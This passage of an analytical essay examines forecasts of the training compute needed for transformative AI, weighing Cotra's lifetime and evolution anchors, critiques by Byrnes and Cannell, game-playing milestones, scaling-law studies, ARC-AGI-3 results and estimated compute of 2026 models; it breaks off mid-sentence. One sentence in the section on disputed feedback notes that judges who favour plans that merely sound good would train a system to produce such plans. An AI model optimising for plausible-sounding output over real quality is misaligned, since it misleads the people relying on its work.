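But a whole lifetime is an odd comparison for a system that learned only one game. Compared with people learning the same game, OpenAI Five needed 39,000 times as much play as a professional, and AlphaGo Zero needed 50 times as many games as Lee Sedol. Multiplying the lifetime anchor by these factors gives 4 × 10^28 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Cotra's median of 10^27 is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, but the range is wide enough to support many other choices almost as well.

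A bigger difficulty is converting experience into computation. All of the large game runs used less than a quarter of the lifetime anchor's 10^24 FLOP, although OpenAI Five had 1,400 lifetimes of play. Its network was tiny compared with a brain, so each hour of play took very little computation. A thousandfold increase in compute follows only if the future system is as large as a brain and still needs as much experience as the small networks did.

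Cotra expected a brain-sized system to need even more experience than OpenAI Five, because larger models had needed more data. Neumann and Gros later found a weaker version of this pattern in board games, but the extra play produced a stronger player, and larger networks learned more from the same amount of play. Whether a brain-sized system would need more experience than OpenAI Five therefore depends on how much harder its task is, which can't be determined from game results.

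Cotra described two ways the lifetime anchor could be right. Engineers might train a large model that learns about as efficiently as a baby, which she thought unlikely within a few years of effort. Or a much smaller model, running at 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s, might be enough if it could learn from feedback every 1 to 10 seconds. If the smaller model needed one piece of feedback per parameter and had about as many parameters as FLOP/s, training it would take between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP.

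The small-model route resembles what the game-playing systems did, since OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions with a network that needed only about 10^10 FLOP/s to play. Cotra doubted that this route would work for transformative AI, because that would mean human designs were far more efficient than the brain. OpenAI Five may have been far more efficient at Dota 2, but a brain can also do many other things.

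### Why a cheap route should already have worked

Cotra also used AlphaStar to judge how much training compute companies could already afford. She estimated that its training run used 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. At that price, 10^24 FLOP would have cost $10 million and 10^26 FLOP would have cost $1 billion. Several companies could have paid these amounts for a system that would transform the economy, but none had built one. She took this as evidence that these amounts of compute were not enough.

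To apply this evidence, she adjusted the probabilities for each amount of compute:

1. Below 10^23 FLOP, she set the probability to zero, since AlphaStar had already used that much.
2. Above 10^27 FLOP, she made no change.
3. In between, she reduced the probability by an amount that shrinks with each factor of ten. An estimate of 10^24 FLOP keeps a quarter of its original probability, 10^25 keeps half, and 10^26 keeps three-quarters.

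The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's, and had little effect on the others. It also raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. When Cotra later explained why she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, she described the cut as "almost a factor of ~2", but a 30% loss is a factor of about 1.4.

In her interview with Filan, Cotra said that if transformative AI cost $1 million to train, somebody would almost certainly have done it already. At $30 billion, she leaned neither way on whether it would already have happened. Filan suggested that a company might hold back if it thought the project could cause human extinction, but Cotra didn't expect companies to be so altruistic.

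The argument works best against the possibility that companies could have just scaled up methods they already had. AlphaStar shows how much compute a company had used for one training run, but DeepMind used it on StarCraft II. Nobody had tried and failed to train a system for a wide range of useful work with that much compute. A company could also have had the money but lacked the right training data or not expected a profit. Cotra allowed for some of this by making the cut gradual.

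She also made a broader economic argument that, if the lifetime anchor were right, the value AI added to the economy each year would soon jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions. She would have expected AI to add more value along the way, and investors to price AI companies much higher than they did in 2020.

Cotra seems to have counted the same evidence twice. She raised the lifetime anchor's median a thousandfold partly because machines need more examples than people do, then gave the hypothesis a low probability partly for the same reason. In the interview, she said that models "always take longer to learn that task than humans do". But once the median is a thousand times a human lifetime, the hypothesis already predicts that machines will learn much less efficiently than people, so finding that they do is not further evidence against it. Her claim that models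 always take longer also became harder to defend in 2023, when BBF matched the human tester's average Atari score after the same two hours of play.

The lifetime anchor has little influence on Cotra's overall forecast. She told Filan that giving all the hypotheses equal weight barely changed the median date or the chance of transformative AI within 30 years. It greatly changed the chance within 5 or 10 years, because the lifetime anchor is the only hypothesis under which the required compute is close to what companies could already buy. A 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that the forecast's main error was underestimating progress in algorithms, not a problem with the anchors.

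Cotra also used AlphaStar to judge the evolution anchor. If nervous systems together perform between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP every second, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than a tenth of a second of evolution. If machines learned no more efficiently than evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which may have resembled tiny jellyfish. But AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II, so she thought the evolution anchor was very likely to be enough compute for transformative AI.

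### A learning algorithm that nobody has yet

Cotra's evidence all comes from deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, considers what would follow if the brain learns in a fundamentally different way. He assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very unlike deep learning, which people could understand but have not yet worked out. He also assumes that they will work it out before anyone builds transformative AI by another method. He doesn't fully believe these assumptions and gives no evidence for them.

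On these assumptions, the amount of experience that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five needed is irrelevant, because an AI that ran the brain's own learning algorithm on similar data should need only about as much experience as a person does. Cotra's argument that a cheap route would already have worked also fails. Companies' failure to build transformative AI for $10 million would show only that nobody had developed the algorithm yet.

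Byrnes also objects to multiplying the brain's computation by a penalty for the inefficiency of human technology. In his view, Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s already includes one, since it is the computation that a human-made computer would need. He illustrates this with electricity. A computer performing 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule would use 200 kilowatts to run at 10^15 FLOP/s, 10,000 times as much as the brain's 20 watts. Nobody would then multiply the 200 kilowatts by another thousand because human technology is usually worse than nature's. (He later added that real chips might be much less efficient than he had assumed.)

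This argument is convincing about hardware but less so about learning. Carlsmith asked how much computation it would take to match the brain with the right software. Cotra's thousandfold increase mostly allows for engineers lacking that software, which Carlsmith's figure does not account for. Her increase counts the same inefficiency twice only if engineers already have the brain's algorithm, as Byrnes assumes.

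He goes further and expects a machine to need less computation than the brain estimate, once engineers have had a few years to improve the code. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in nanoseconds, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication would take it far longer. Similarly, one line of code that calculates a sine wave could replace a program that simulates 30 neurons producing a regular rhythm. The brain estimate assumes something closer to the simulation, so running the same algorithm directly should take less computation.

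Go offers some support for a ratio below one. KataGo reached roughly professional strength with about a thousandth of the computation in a human expert's practice, using the central estimate of the brain's computation rate. But KataGo used a small network that played about a million games, so its low compute came from a very different approach to the one Byrnes describes. The result shows that learning one skill can take less computation than a human brain uses while practising it, but it is weak evidence about the computation needed to learn everything that a person learns.

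If the ratio is below one, training would take less than 10^24 FLOP and cost under $10 million. Byrnes considers this plausible, meaning that he gives it a probability above about 25%. He also thinks it plausible that reliable, large-scale training would follow within ten years of someone working out the algorithm. Deep learning took about seven years to go from AlexNet to GPT-2, a language model with over a billion parameters. He guesses that a new method could make comparable progress in three to six years, because much of the equipment and expertise would carry over.

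Byrnes used AlphaStar to estimate how long the training run would take. He reasoned that AlphaStar had performed 10^23 FLOP in 14 days, so 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days on the same hardware. But the 14-day run produced the earlier version, which beat TLO and MaNa, while the estimate of about 10^23 FLOP is for the published version, which trained for 44 days. The corrected time is about 440 days, or 26 seconds of simulated life per second of training.

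More chips would shorten training only if the algorithm could divide its work among them. AlphaStar and AlphaZero played many games at once and combined what they learned from each. A brain-like learner might need most of its experiences in order, as a child learns multiplication before algebra. Byrnes still thinks it plausible that training runs would add less than five years in total, since brains already process an enormous amount in parallel.

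Cotra and Byrnes disagree less than their figures suggest. Cotra estimated the compute needed for transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of further work, while Byrnes describes what might happen after a breakthrough. His reply shows that the low probability she gave to the lifetime anchor depends on transformative AI coming from deep learning or something like it, but he gives no reason to expect the breakthrough soon.

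### Ranking brains and machines on one scale

Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that machines need no large penalty. He proposed that the capability of the best systems, biological or artificial, is roughly proportional to their total training compute, which he calculated as computation per step times the number of training steps. For an animal, this is the computation its brain performs before adulthood.

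For a brain, he multiplied the number of synapses by 100 operations per second and by the time the animal takes to mature. A cat has about 1.2 × 10^12 synapses and takes about 2 × 10^7 seconds to mature, which gives roughly 2 × 10^21 operations. He chose 17 brains, parts of brains and neural networks, in what he called a semi-random selection, and sorted them by this total. The table shows some of them.

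| Brain or program | Total training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| DQN (Atari games) | 4 × 10^15 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet (image recognition) | 5 × 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT (Minecraft) | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 (language) | 3 × 10^23 |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 |

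Cannell argued that this order matches most people's sense of which animals and programs are more capable. The match is clear among the animals, and machines with more compute tend to be more general. If the pattern continues, a machine with a suitable design could match a person after about 10^25 operations of training. He expected large projects to reach that level between 2026 and 2032, and put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75%.

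He also disputed that machines are wasteful with data. In most of his examples, a system could store roughly as much information as it learned from. By his estimates, a human brain can store 10^15 bits and takes in about 10^16 by age 30, while GPT-3 could store 3 × 10^12 bits and learned from 5 × 10^12. On this view, brains and machines both need a lot of data because they have a lot of capacity to fill.

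AlphaGo fits that rule poorly. Its parameters held about 2 × 10^8 bits, while the human games it trained on supplied about 2 × 10^11, a thousand times more, even without counting self-play. Cannell noted that networks like this reuse the same parameters across the whole board, which makes their capacity look smaller than it is. This may explain the gap, but it also lets the analyst choose which measure of capacity to use, which makes the rule easier to satisfy.

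Commenters objected most to the comparisons between machines and animals. VPT is an OpenAI program that learned to craft diamond tools in Minecraft, mostly by imitating videos of people playing. One commenter, who helped organise a Minecraft competition for AI systems, disputed Cannell's original statement that VPT played as well as trained humans, which Cannell then corrected. The same commenter rated VPT well below a cat, because Minecraft is much less varied than the real world and VPT may have memorised common human strategies without being good at planning. Another commenter pointed out that a patient trainer can teach a cat to respond to new commands, which VPT could not learn to do.

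Cannell replied that a cat could hardly learn to make diamond tools, even with its brain connected to the game, and that a system like VPT might do well in a simulation of a cat's life. Neither experiment has been done, so the ranking of VPT against a cat rests on intuition. This seriously weakens the model, because its main evidence is that its ranking looks right.

The commenter also objected that PaLM, a Google language model, was far below human level, even though its training took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the table gives for the language areas of the brain. Cannell thought PaLM was comparable to those areas and surpassed typical people at some language tasks. He added that no single large model was likely to become AGI, because general intelligence also needs the right design, training environment and goals. That answer protects his forecast but weakens his model, because if compute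 is necessary but not sufficient, a disappointing system trained with a lot of compute is no evidence against the model.

How machines rank against animals also depends on the compute rate assumed for the brain. Cannell's method puts the human brain at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the central figure used here. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the total for every brain in the table would be a thousand times smaller, and AlphaGo would rank above a raven instead of below a cat. The animals would stay in the same order, so their ranking can't show which rate is right.

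Go programs are a better test than cats because their skill has been measured. KataGo played at roughly the level of a strong professional after 4 × 10^19 FLOP of training, just above a lizard on the compute scale. AlphaGo Zero used about 10^22 FLOP, between a cat and a raven, to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. By the end of its 40-day run, it had passed the raven and was close to GPT-3. These programs differ much more in compute than in what they can do, since they all play only Go.

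Cannell could reply that his model describes the best systems for a given amount of compute, and that skill and generality both require compute. AlphaGo Zero used its compute to become superhuman at one game, when the same compute might have trained a system to do many things less well. If so, a game-playing system's place in the table doesn't show how capable it is in general. Under the model, compute could still limit what a system can learn, but game results could not show how much compute general intelligence requires.

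## How games differ from open-ended work

Most differences between games and open-ended work, such as running a laboratory or a company, suggest that the compute ratio would be higher outside games. Shared learning is the main exception, because a general system can spread the compute from one training run over many skills. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but only in games and toy problems, so the direction of the effects is better supported than their size.

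### Practice in simulation

A program can practise a game much faster than real time. OpenAI Five played about 250 years of Dota 2 a day. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles and games, built its own game engine to reach at least 1,000 frames per second (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

Laboratories and companies cannot run faster than real time, as simulated games can. Cells take time to grow, and a firm may wait months to find out whether a product sells. OpenAI's second Dota 2 run used up to 9,000 years of play, and 9,000 laboratories would need a year to collect as much experience. Cotra recognised this problem in her forecast. She thought a system whose feedback took years to arrive would have to run faster than real time and could get only a tiny share of its data from interacting with people.

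When practice requires waiting for the physical world, developers would probably use more computation on each hour of it, as they did with the Atari program BBF. The experience ratio would then fall, while the compute ratio could rise or fall. Some valuable work, such as testing code or checking a mathematical proof, avoids this wait because it already happens on computers.

Simulating an environment also takes computation, which forecasts based on the brain tend to leave out. Cotra's formula multiplies the computation a network does per second by the seconds of experience it needs, and has no term for running the environment the network practises in. For OpenAI Five, the game engine cost about half as much as the GPUs that ran and trained the network, so leaving it out would not have mattered much, but a realistic simulation of a chemistry laboratory could cost far more.

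*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) counts the compute used to run the environment as well as the network. If a network has *N* parameters and trains for *E* steps, and each environment step takes as much compute as running a network with *N*ₑ parameters, total compute is proportional to (*N* + *N*ₑ) × *E*.

If running the environment takes as much compute as running a network of 10 billion parameters, training a network of 100 million parameters in it takes 101 times the compute that a forecast without the environment would predict. Enlarging the network to 10 billion parameters would only about double the compute per step, and larger networks usually need fewer steps to reach the same skill. Hilton and colleagues conclude that it is usually inefficient to train a network that takes much less compute to run than its environment.

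In a well-planned training run, simulating the environment should not multiply the total compute by a large factor unless the simulator uses more compute than the network. For a network as large as a brain, the simulator would have to use more than about 10^15 FLOP/s. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) treats simulation as a small addition to the compute needed to run the model, and self-play as a larger one.

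The omission matters more for the evolution anchor, which leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. If that took as much computation as Cotra's upper estimate for their nervous systems, 10^25 FLOP/s, there would be 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for each of the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres. That is enough to evaluate AlphaZero's Go network about once per second. Nobody knows how detailed an environment would have to be for intelligence to evolve in it, so this could be plenty or far too little.

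### Late and disputed feedback

A game of Go ends within hours with a result both players accept, whereas a research programme can take years to succeed or fail, and experts may still disagree about which it did. Cotra's formula makes training compute proportional to the horizon length, which grows with the wait for a useful signal.

She thought transformative AI might need very long horizons because it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Evolution took whole generations to select animals for their ability to learn, so it might also take months or years of experience to tell which of two systems learns better.

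Hilton and colleagues tested the effect of a longer horizon on a deliberately simple task, labelling handwritten digits:

1. The network sees a digit, chooses a label and immediately receives a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. Each digit is independent of the ones before it.
2. With a horizon of 1, the training method credits the reward only to the latest answer.
3. With a horizon of *h*, it also credits earlier answers, multiplying the credit by 1 − 2/(*h* + 1) for each step back. At the longest horizon, 256, this factor is 0.992, so hundreds of earlier answers get some credit for a reward they did nothing to earn.
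4. The researchers counted how many answers each network had to give before it reached 99% accuracy.

Misplaced credit adds random noise to the network's training updates. According to the researchers' analysis, part of this noise comes from the task and the rest grows almost in proportion to *h*. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, so the experience needed should grow linearly with *h*, as *a* + *b* × *h*, where *a* and *b* depend on the network and the target accuracy. The measurements fitted this line closely, although less well for short horizons and larger networks.

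The constant *a* can greatly change a forecast. Suppose *a* is a million answers and *b* is 10,000. Raising the horizon from 1 to 10,000 then increases the experience needed from 1.01 million answers to 101 million, a factor of 100. A forecaster who assumed experience was proportional to the horizon would have predicted a factor of 10,000. The two approaches agree only when the horizon is long enough to make *a* negligible, and Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether any realistic tasks reach that point.

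Longer horizons may also help explain why some existing tasks need more training than others. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on one-against-one Dota 2 than on the digits with a horizon of 1. Earlier work on networks that generate data found that small images needed only about 20 times as much training as language. Hilton and colleagues suspect that Dota 2 has a longer horizon in a general sense, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

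The digit experiment leaves out some of the hardest parts of open-ended work. The network earned a reward for every right answer, so it never had to search for a way to succeed. In many tasks, random actions would almost never succeed. When the ARC Prize Foundation checked its games, it required that a program taking a million random actions not complete any level after the introductory one. If such a program learned only from completing levels, it would have nothing to learn from on those later levels.

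The experiment also had correct labels for every digit. If judges of open-ended work disagree, each verdict carries less information. A reliable verdict on whether a plan was good or bad carries up to one bit. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, the verdict carries at most 0.03 bits, so a learner needs at least 34 times as many verdicts to get the same information. This calculation assumes the errors are random. If judges consistently prefer plans that merely sound good, more verdicts will train the system to produce those plans.

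Cotra also gave several reasons why the horizon might be shorter than it looks. People can reward behaviour that they expect to bring benefits later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A long decision can be a chain of short reasoning steps, and a system could learn each step separately. Long-term strategy may also be simple compared with the skills needed to carry it out. OpenAI Five beat the world champions with a horizon much shorter than a whole game. Cotra put it at about two minutes in 2020 and at five to ten minutes in a later interview. In her view, its excellent short-term fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

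Her example of the last possibility is a robot that must learn to walk and then to choose between going left and right. It gets feedback on its walking quickly, but on its choice only after 10,000 steps. If walking takes 10,000 times as many parameters to represent as the choice does, the average horizon is only about two steps. It is unclear how many real tasks are like this.

Developers can also shorten the horizon at the start of training. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes a method for training AI agents on tasks with a single yes-or-no reward at the end. The method varies the length of the interaction depending on how competent the agent has become.

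These methods are easiest to use when a computer can check the result. The ARC Prize Foundation says that AI systems that reason step by step can automate a field if they know enough about it and get exact feedback on whether they are right, but that collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive. Late or disputed feedback will therefore probably raise the compute ratio, but by much less in programming than in running a company.

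### Wider tasks and shared learning

A wider task usually needs a larger network, to represent more skills, and more examples to learn them from. Training compute grows with both, since it is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of examples.

The example in the table uses invented numbers. It starts with a 100-million-parameter network that learns one skill from 10 billion examples, then shows different ways of covering ten skills.

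| What the developer trains | Parameters | Examples | Total FLOP | FLOP per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 10^8 | 10^10 | 6 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^18 |
| Ten separate networks | 10^8 each | 10^10 each | 6 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^18 |
| One network, if the skills have nothing in common | 10^9 | 10^11 | 6 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^19 |
| One network, if the skills overlap heavily | 2 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^10 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 2.4 × 10^18 |

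If ten skills have nothing in common, a single network that learns all of them takes a hundred times as much computation as a network that learns one, and ten times as much as ten separate networks. The increase is smaller if data grows more slowly than the network. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* allows data to grow as slowly as the square root of the number of parameters, which would reduce the hundredfold increase to 32-fold. Some designs reduce computation further by using only part of the network for each example.

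A person learns all ten skills with the same brain, so if the skills are unrelated, learning them takes ten times as much time and brain computation as learning one. The machine's computation grows by a factor of 32 to 100, so the ratio of machine to human computation rises by a factor of about 3 to 10.

Experiments on board games support the first half of this argument, that larger tasks take machines much more computation. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Each time he made the board one cell wider and longer, the computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold. His largest runs used about 10^12 FLOP on a 3 × 3 board and 10^17 FLOP on a 9 × 9 board. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 10^17 FLOP in 100 seconds, so a forecaster who measured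 the compute ratio on small board games would get a tiny number.

Jones did not test how much longer people take to learn on larger boards, so his results do not show that the ratio rises. Human and machine effort could grow at similar rates. Someone might master the 3 × 3 board in a minute, and a hundred thousand times as long is about 1,700 hours, a believable amount of practice for becoming very good on the 9 × 9 board.

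The experiments do show that the compute needed within one game can be predictable. Jones found that results from small boards predicted those from larger ones. In two other games, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues correctly predicted the results of training runs up to 100 times larger than their experiments (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026). Neither study predicts the compute needed to move from one kind of task to another.

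A larger network could offset some of its extra compute by learning from fewer actions, but the available estimate of this effect is small. Hilton and colleagues used their results on StarPilot, a simple shooting game, to estimate that an infinitely large network would need about half as many actions as their largest real network to reach the same score. It would still need 18 million actions, about 10,000 times as many as a person, to reach a score that a person can get within a few games. They point out that this comparison is unfair because people already know how to recognise objects.

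The last row of the table shows how shared learning can reduce the training compute needed per skill. If ten skills overlap so much that a network only twice as large can learn them all from twice as many examples, the compute per skill falls by 60%. Reading, arithmetic and planning, for example, are useful in most office jobs, and a system that learns them once does not have to relearn them for each job.

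People also apply what they learn in one skill to others. If ten overlapping skills took a person only twice as long as one, the person's computation would double while the machine's quadrupled, so the compute ratio would still rise. The machine has a clearer advantage when the number of skills is very large. If one training run of 10^26 FLOP produced expert ability in 1,000 fields, it would use 10^23 FLOP per field, or 2.8 times the brain computation in 10,000 hours of practice. A person would need more than 1,100 years to practise every field for that long.

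Game-playing programs provide little evidence of such large savings. Practising 13 Atari games beforehand reduced the play needed on some new ones by a factor of two to five. But most of the famous programs learned only one game, so their developers could not spread the training compute across several.

### Which tasks became milestones

The compute ratio can be measured only for tasks that a machine has learned. The famous game-playing systems learned tasks that companies could afford to train for between 2015 and 2019, so harder tasks are missing from the comparison.

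A rough calculation shows how strong this selection could be. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* estimates that computation in the largest runs of the period cost about a dollar per 10^17 FLOP, and that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar each cost in the low millions of dollars. A budget of $3 million would have bought 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about eight times the brain computation in 10,000 hours of practice. The highest ratio among the milestones is 6.7, for AlphaGo Zero's longer run. A task with a ratio of 1,000 would have cost $360 million, which nobody was likely to spend to win a game.

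In her 2020 report, Cotra estimated the cost of training a system to pick up unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed an hour of play before each useful signal and a network of about 3 billion parameters, larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's. The total was 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million. She found it "unsurprising" that nobody had demonstrated this ability, because it was not worth much.

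Developers can also simplify a task until they have enough compute to train on it. OpenAI Five's developers, for example, limited the game to 17 characters. Researchers who study how compute requirements grow make similar choices. Jones picked Hex partly because it ran quickly on a GPU, and Hilton and colleagues picked three of their games partly because the results were less erratic than in other games.

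Because of this selection, the milestones' ratios underestimate the ratios for harder tasks. The size of this bias is hard to estimate because it depends on tasks that nobody attempted and on failed attempts whose total compute was never published.

There are also reasons not to make a large correction. TD-Gammon and the poker program Pluribus used far less compute than companies could have bought, so budgets did not determine every result. KataGo learned Go with less compute than earlier programs, so the first ratios for Go were higher than better methods require. But that reduction does not show how much compute a machine would need for a task that none has learned, and I think the selection of games is a good reason to treat their ratios as closer to a minimum than an average.

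### Skill bought with practice

A more basic objection is that skill at a game may be weak evidence of general ability, however much computation it took. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. A person who plays chess well must have used general abilities to learn it, because nobody is born knowing chess. A machine can reach the same skill if its developers build in their own knowledge or give it unlimited practice. Chollet said that either method could produce skill without making the system any better at handling something new.

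His example is a lookup table that stores past situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and repeats its action. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would be useless at anything else. If game-playing networks work like this, the compute ratio for a game measures how much compute it takes to practise nearly every kind of situation in it, which nobody could do for open-ended work.

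KataGo's blind spot supports Chollet's view, because a program that really understood Go should not lose to a trick that amateurs can see through. He also pointed out that ordinary players beat OpenAI Five within days of its public release, although very few teams did.

The comparison with a lookup table is overstated for Go, however. AlphaGo Zero's longer run produced about 4 billion positions, but the first five moves can be played in about 6 trillion ways, so the network must have learned patterns that apply to positions it had never seen. Chollet accepted that such systems can handle new examples of a familiar task, which he called "local generalization", but he distinguished this from the ability to handle an unfamiliar task.

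A forecaster who uses compute ratios could also reply that the ratio includes the compute used for all that practice. If a system can learn a skill through practice, the forecaster wants to know how much compute that practice takes. This reply works for tasks that computers can simulate and score, but not for tasks for which nobody can supply the practice.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Even if we define intelligence as efficient learning, as Chollet does, the evidence has changed a great deal since 2019.

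Chollet helped design ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that measures how efficiently a player learns. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions they take compared with people, so they can't practice without limit on the test games. In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares its play with that of about 500 members of the public. In one near-perfect run, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few actions. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and that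 he brought forward his forecast for AGI.

Astra's score depended on the software connecting it to the games. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software with the higher score. But people also remember their earlier reasoning when they play, so the second arrangement seems a reasonable comparison with human players. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the best entry in a separate competition scored 72.56% with open-source software that can run offline.

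Practice may still account for some of this ability. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers' systems had trained on many puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour numbering without having been given it. If Astra had practised on thousands of similar games, it would have had a large advantage over the people in the comparison. But it would also have learned something more general than one game, which is the ability Cotra estimated would cost $200 million. Astra's result is better evidence for shared learning than any of the game milestones, because one general model handled many new games without a separate training run for each.

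Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result measures experience and leaves out the computation a model does between actions and in its earlier training. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity needed to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The price of a run covers more than electricity, but the gap suggests that Astra may have used far more computation than people while taking fewer actions. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real-world work.

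## What the training of general models shows

Carey and Cotra had to extrapolate from games because nobody had trained a general system worth comparing with a person. Since then, companies have trained general models with up to about 500 times the lifetime anchor's 10^24 FLOP. These models can help prove famous conjectures and can learn some unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people, but they have not transformed the economy. So at the central estimate of the brain's computing rate, Cotra was right to expect that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough with the methods of her time. Her thousandfold increase is harder to judge because algorithms have improved much faster than she predicted.

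### How much compute the largest runs use

The largest training run with a public compute estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of Cotra's original median of 10^27. That is 500 human lifetimes of brain computation if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, 5 if it runs at 10^17, and 50,000 if it runs at 10^13.

Much less is known about the models of 2026. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) found that no company had reported the training compute of any leading model, and that almost none of those from the past year had even a rough outside estimate. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) points out that without these figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent progress came from more compute and how much from better methods.

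When a developer gives too little information about a language model, Epoch AI infers the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute and ability are related, because they already assume a relationship.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable of their time, according to a Chinese technology press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that Anthropic later confirmed that the limit covers every stage of training.

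There may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about training compute and replied to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded the limit. He uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for a run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* gives a higher estimate of about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. It assumes 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at low precision, running for three months at 40% utilisation, which comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. But this is what a company's chips could have done in three months, which may be more than it used for one model. Anthropic's statement makes the lower figures more believable.

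Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI departed from this trend with GPT-5. The model's first stage of training would have required 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, but OpenAI used less compute than it had for the previous model, GPT-4.5, according to the newsletter Transformer.

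### What the models can do

In 2026, a person working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the announcement, which Willison quotes on his blog, the method also settles the generalised hypothesis, and the person and Claude formalised the whole argument.

The same generation of models is less reliable at ordinary office work. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models on tasks from Epoch staff's jobs. None of the models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest overall benchmark scores, met Epoch's standard for employees. Tasks from one small research organisation do not represent the whole economy, but Cotra's forecast was about a model that could do a wide range of such work.

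A general model's total training compute is a poor guide to its skill at any one task, such as chess. In August 2025, Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a chess tournament for general models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against Grok 4, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, estimated o3's play at around 1,200 Elo, the level of a casual club player. Grok 4 played badly, although its training had used 50,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as AlphaZero's chess run and 14,000 times as much as a human brain performs in 10,000 hours of practice. Both models are now more than a year old, and their successors may well play better, but the ratio to human practice would still be misleading because almost none of the computation went into chess.

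GPT-6 Astra, a general model, needed fewer actions than most people to work out the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. This result is the closest thing to a direct test of Cotra's estimate that training a system to pick up new video games as quickly as a person would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP with 2020 methods. OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute. If it was near 10^26 FLOP, Cotra's estimate was reasonable or somewhat high, because Astra learned a great deal besides games. Its developers also had six more years of research to draw on.

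### More words than anyone could hear

The game-playing systems needed far more experience than people, but most of them had tiny networks. It was unclear whether a much larger network would need less experience. Language models provide some evidence. So far, their developers have increased both network size and the amount of experience.

*Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), an essay by a mathematician, gives round figures of 10^13 words or tokens for training a large model and 10^8 to 10^9 words for a person by adulthood. Reaching 10^9 words in 18 years would take about 150,000 words a day, or listening to someone talk at normal speed for every waking minute, so the true figure for most people is probably nearer 10^8.

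Nesov's guess about the Claude Opus 4 models makes it possible to work out both parts of the compute ratio. It is only a guess, but the total it implies fits Anthropic's limit:

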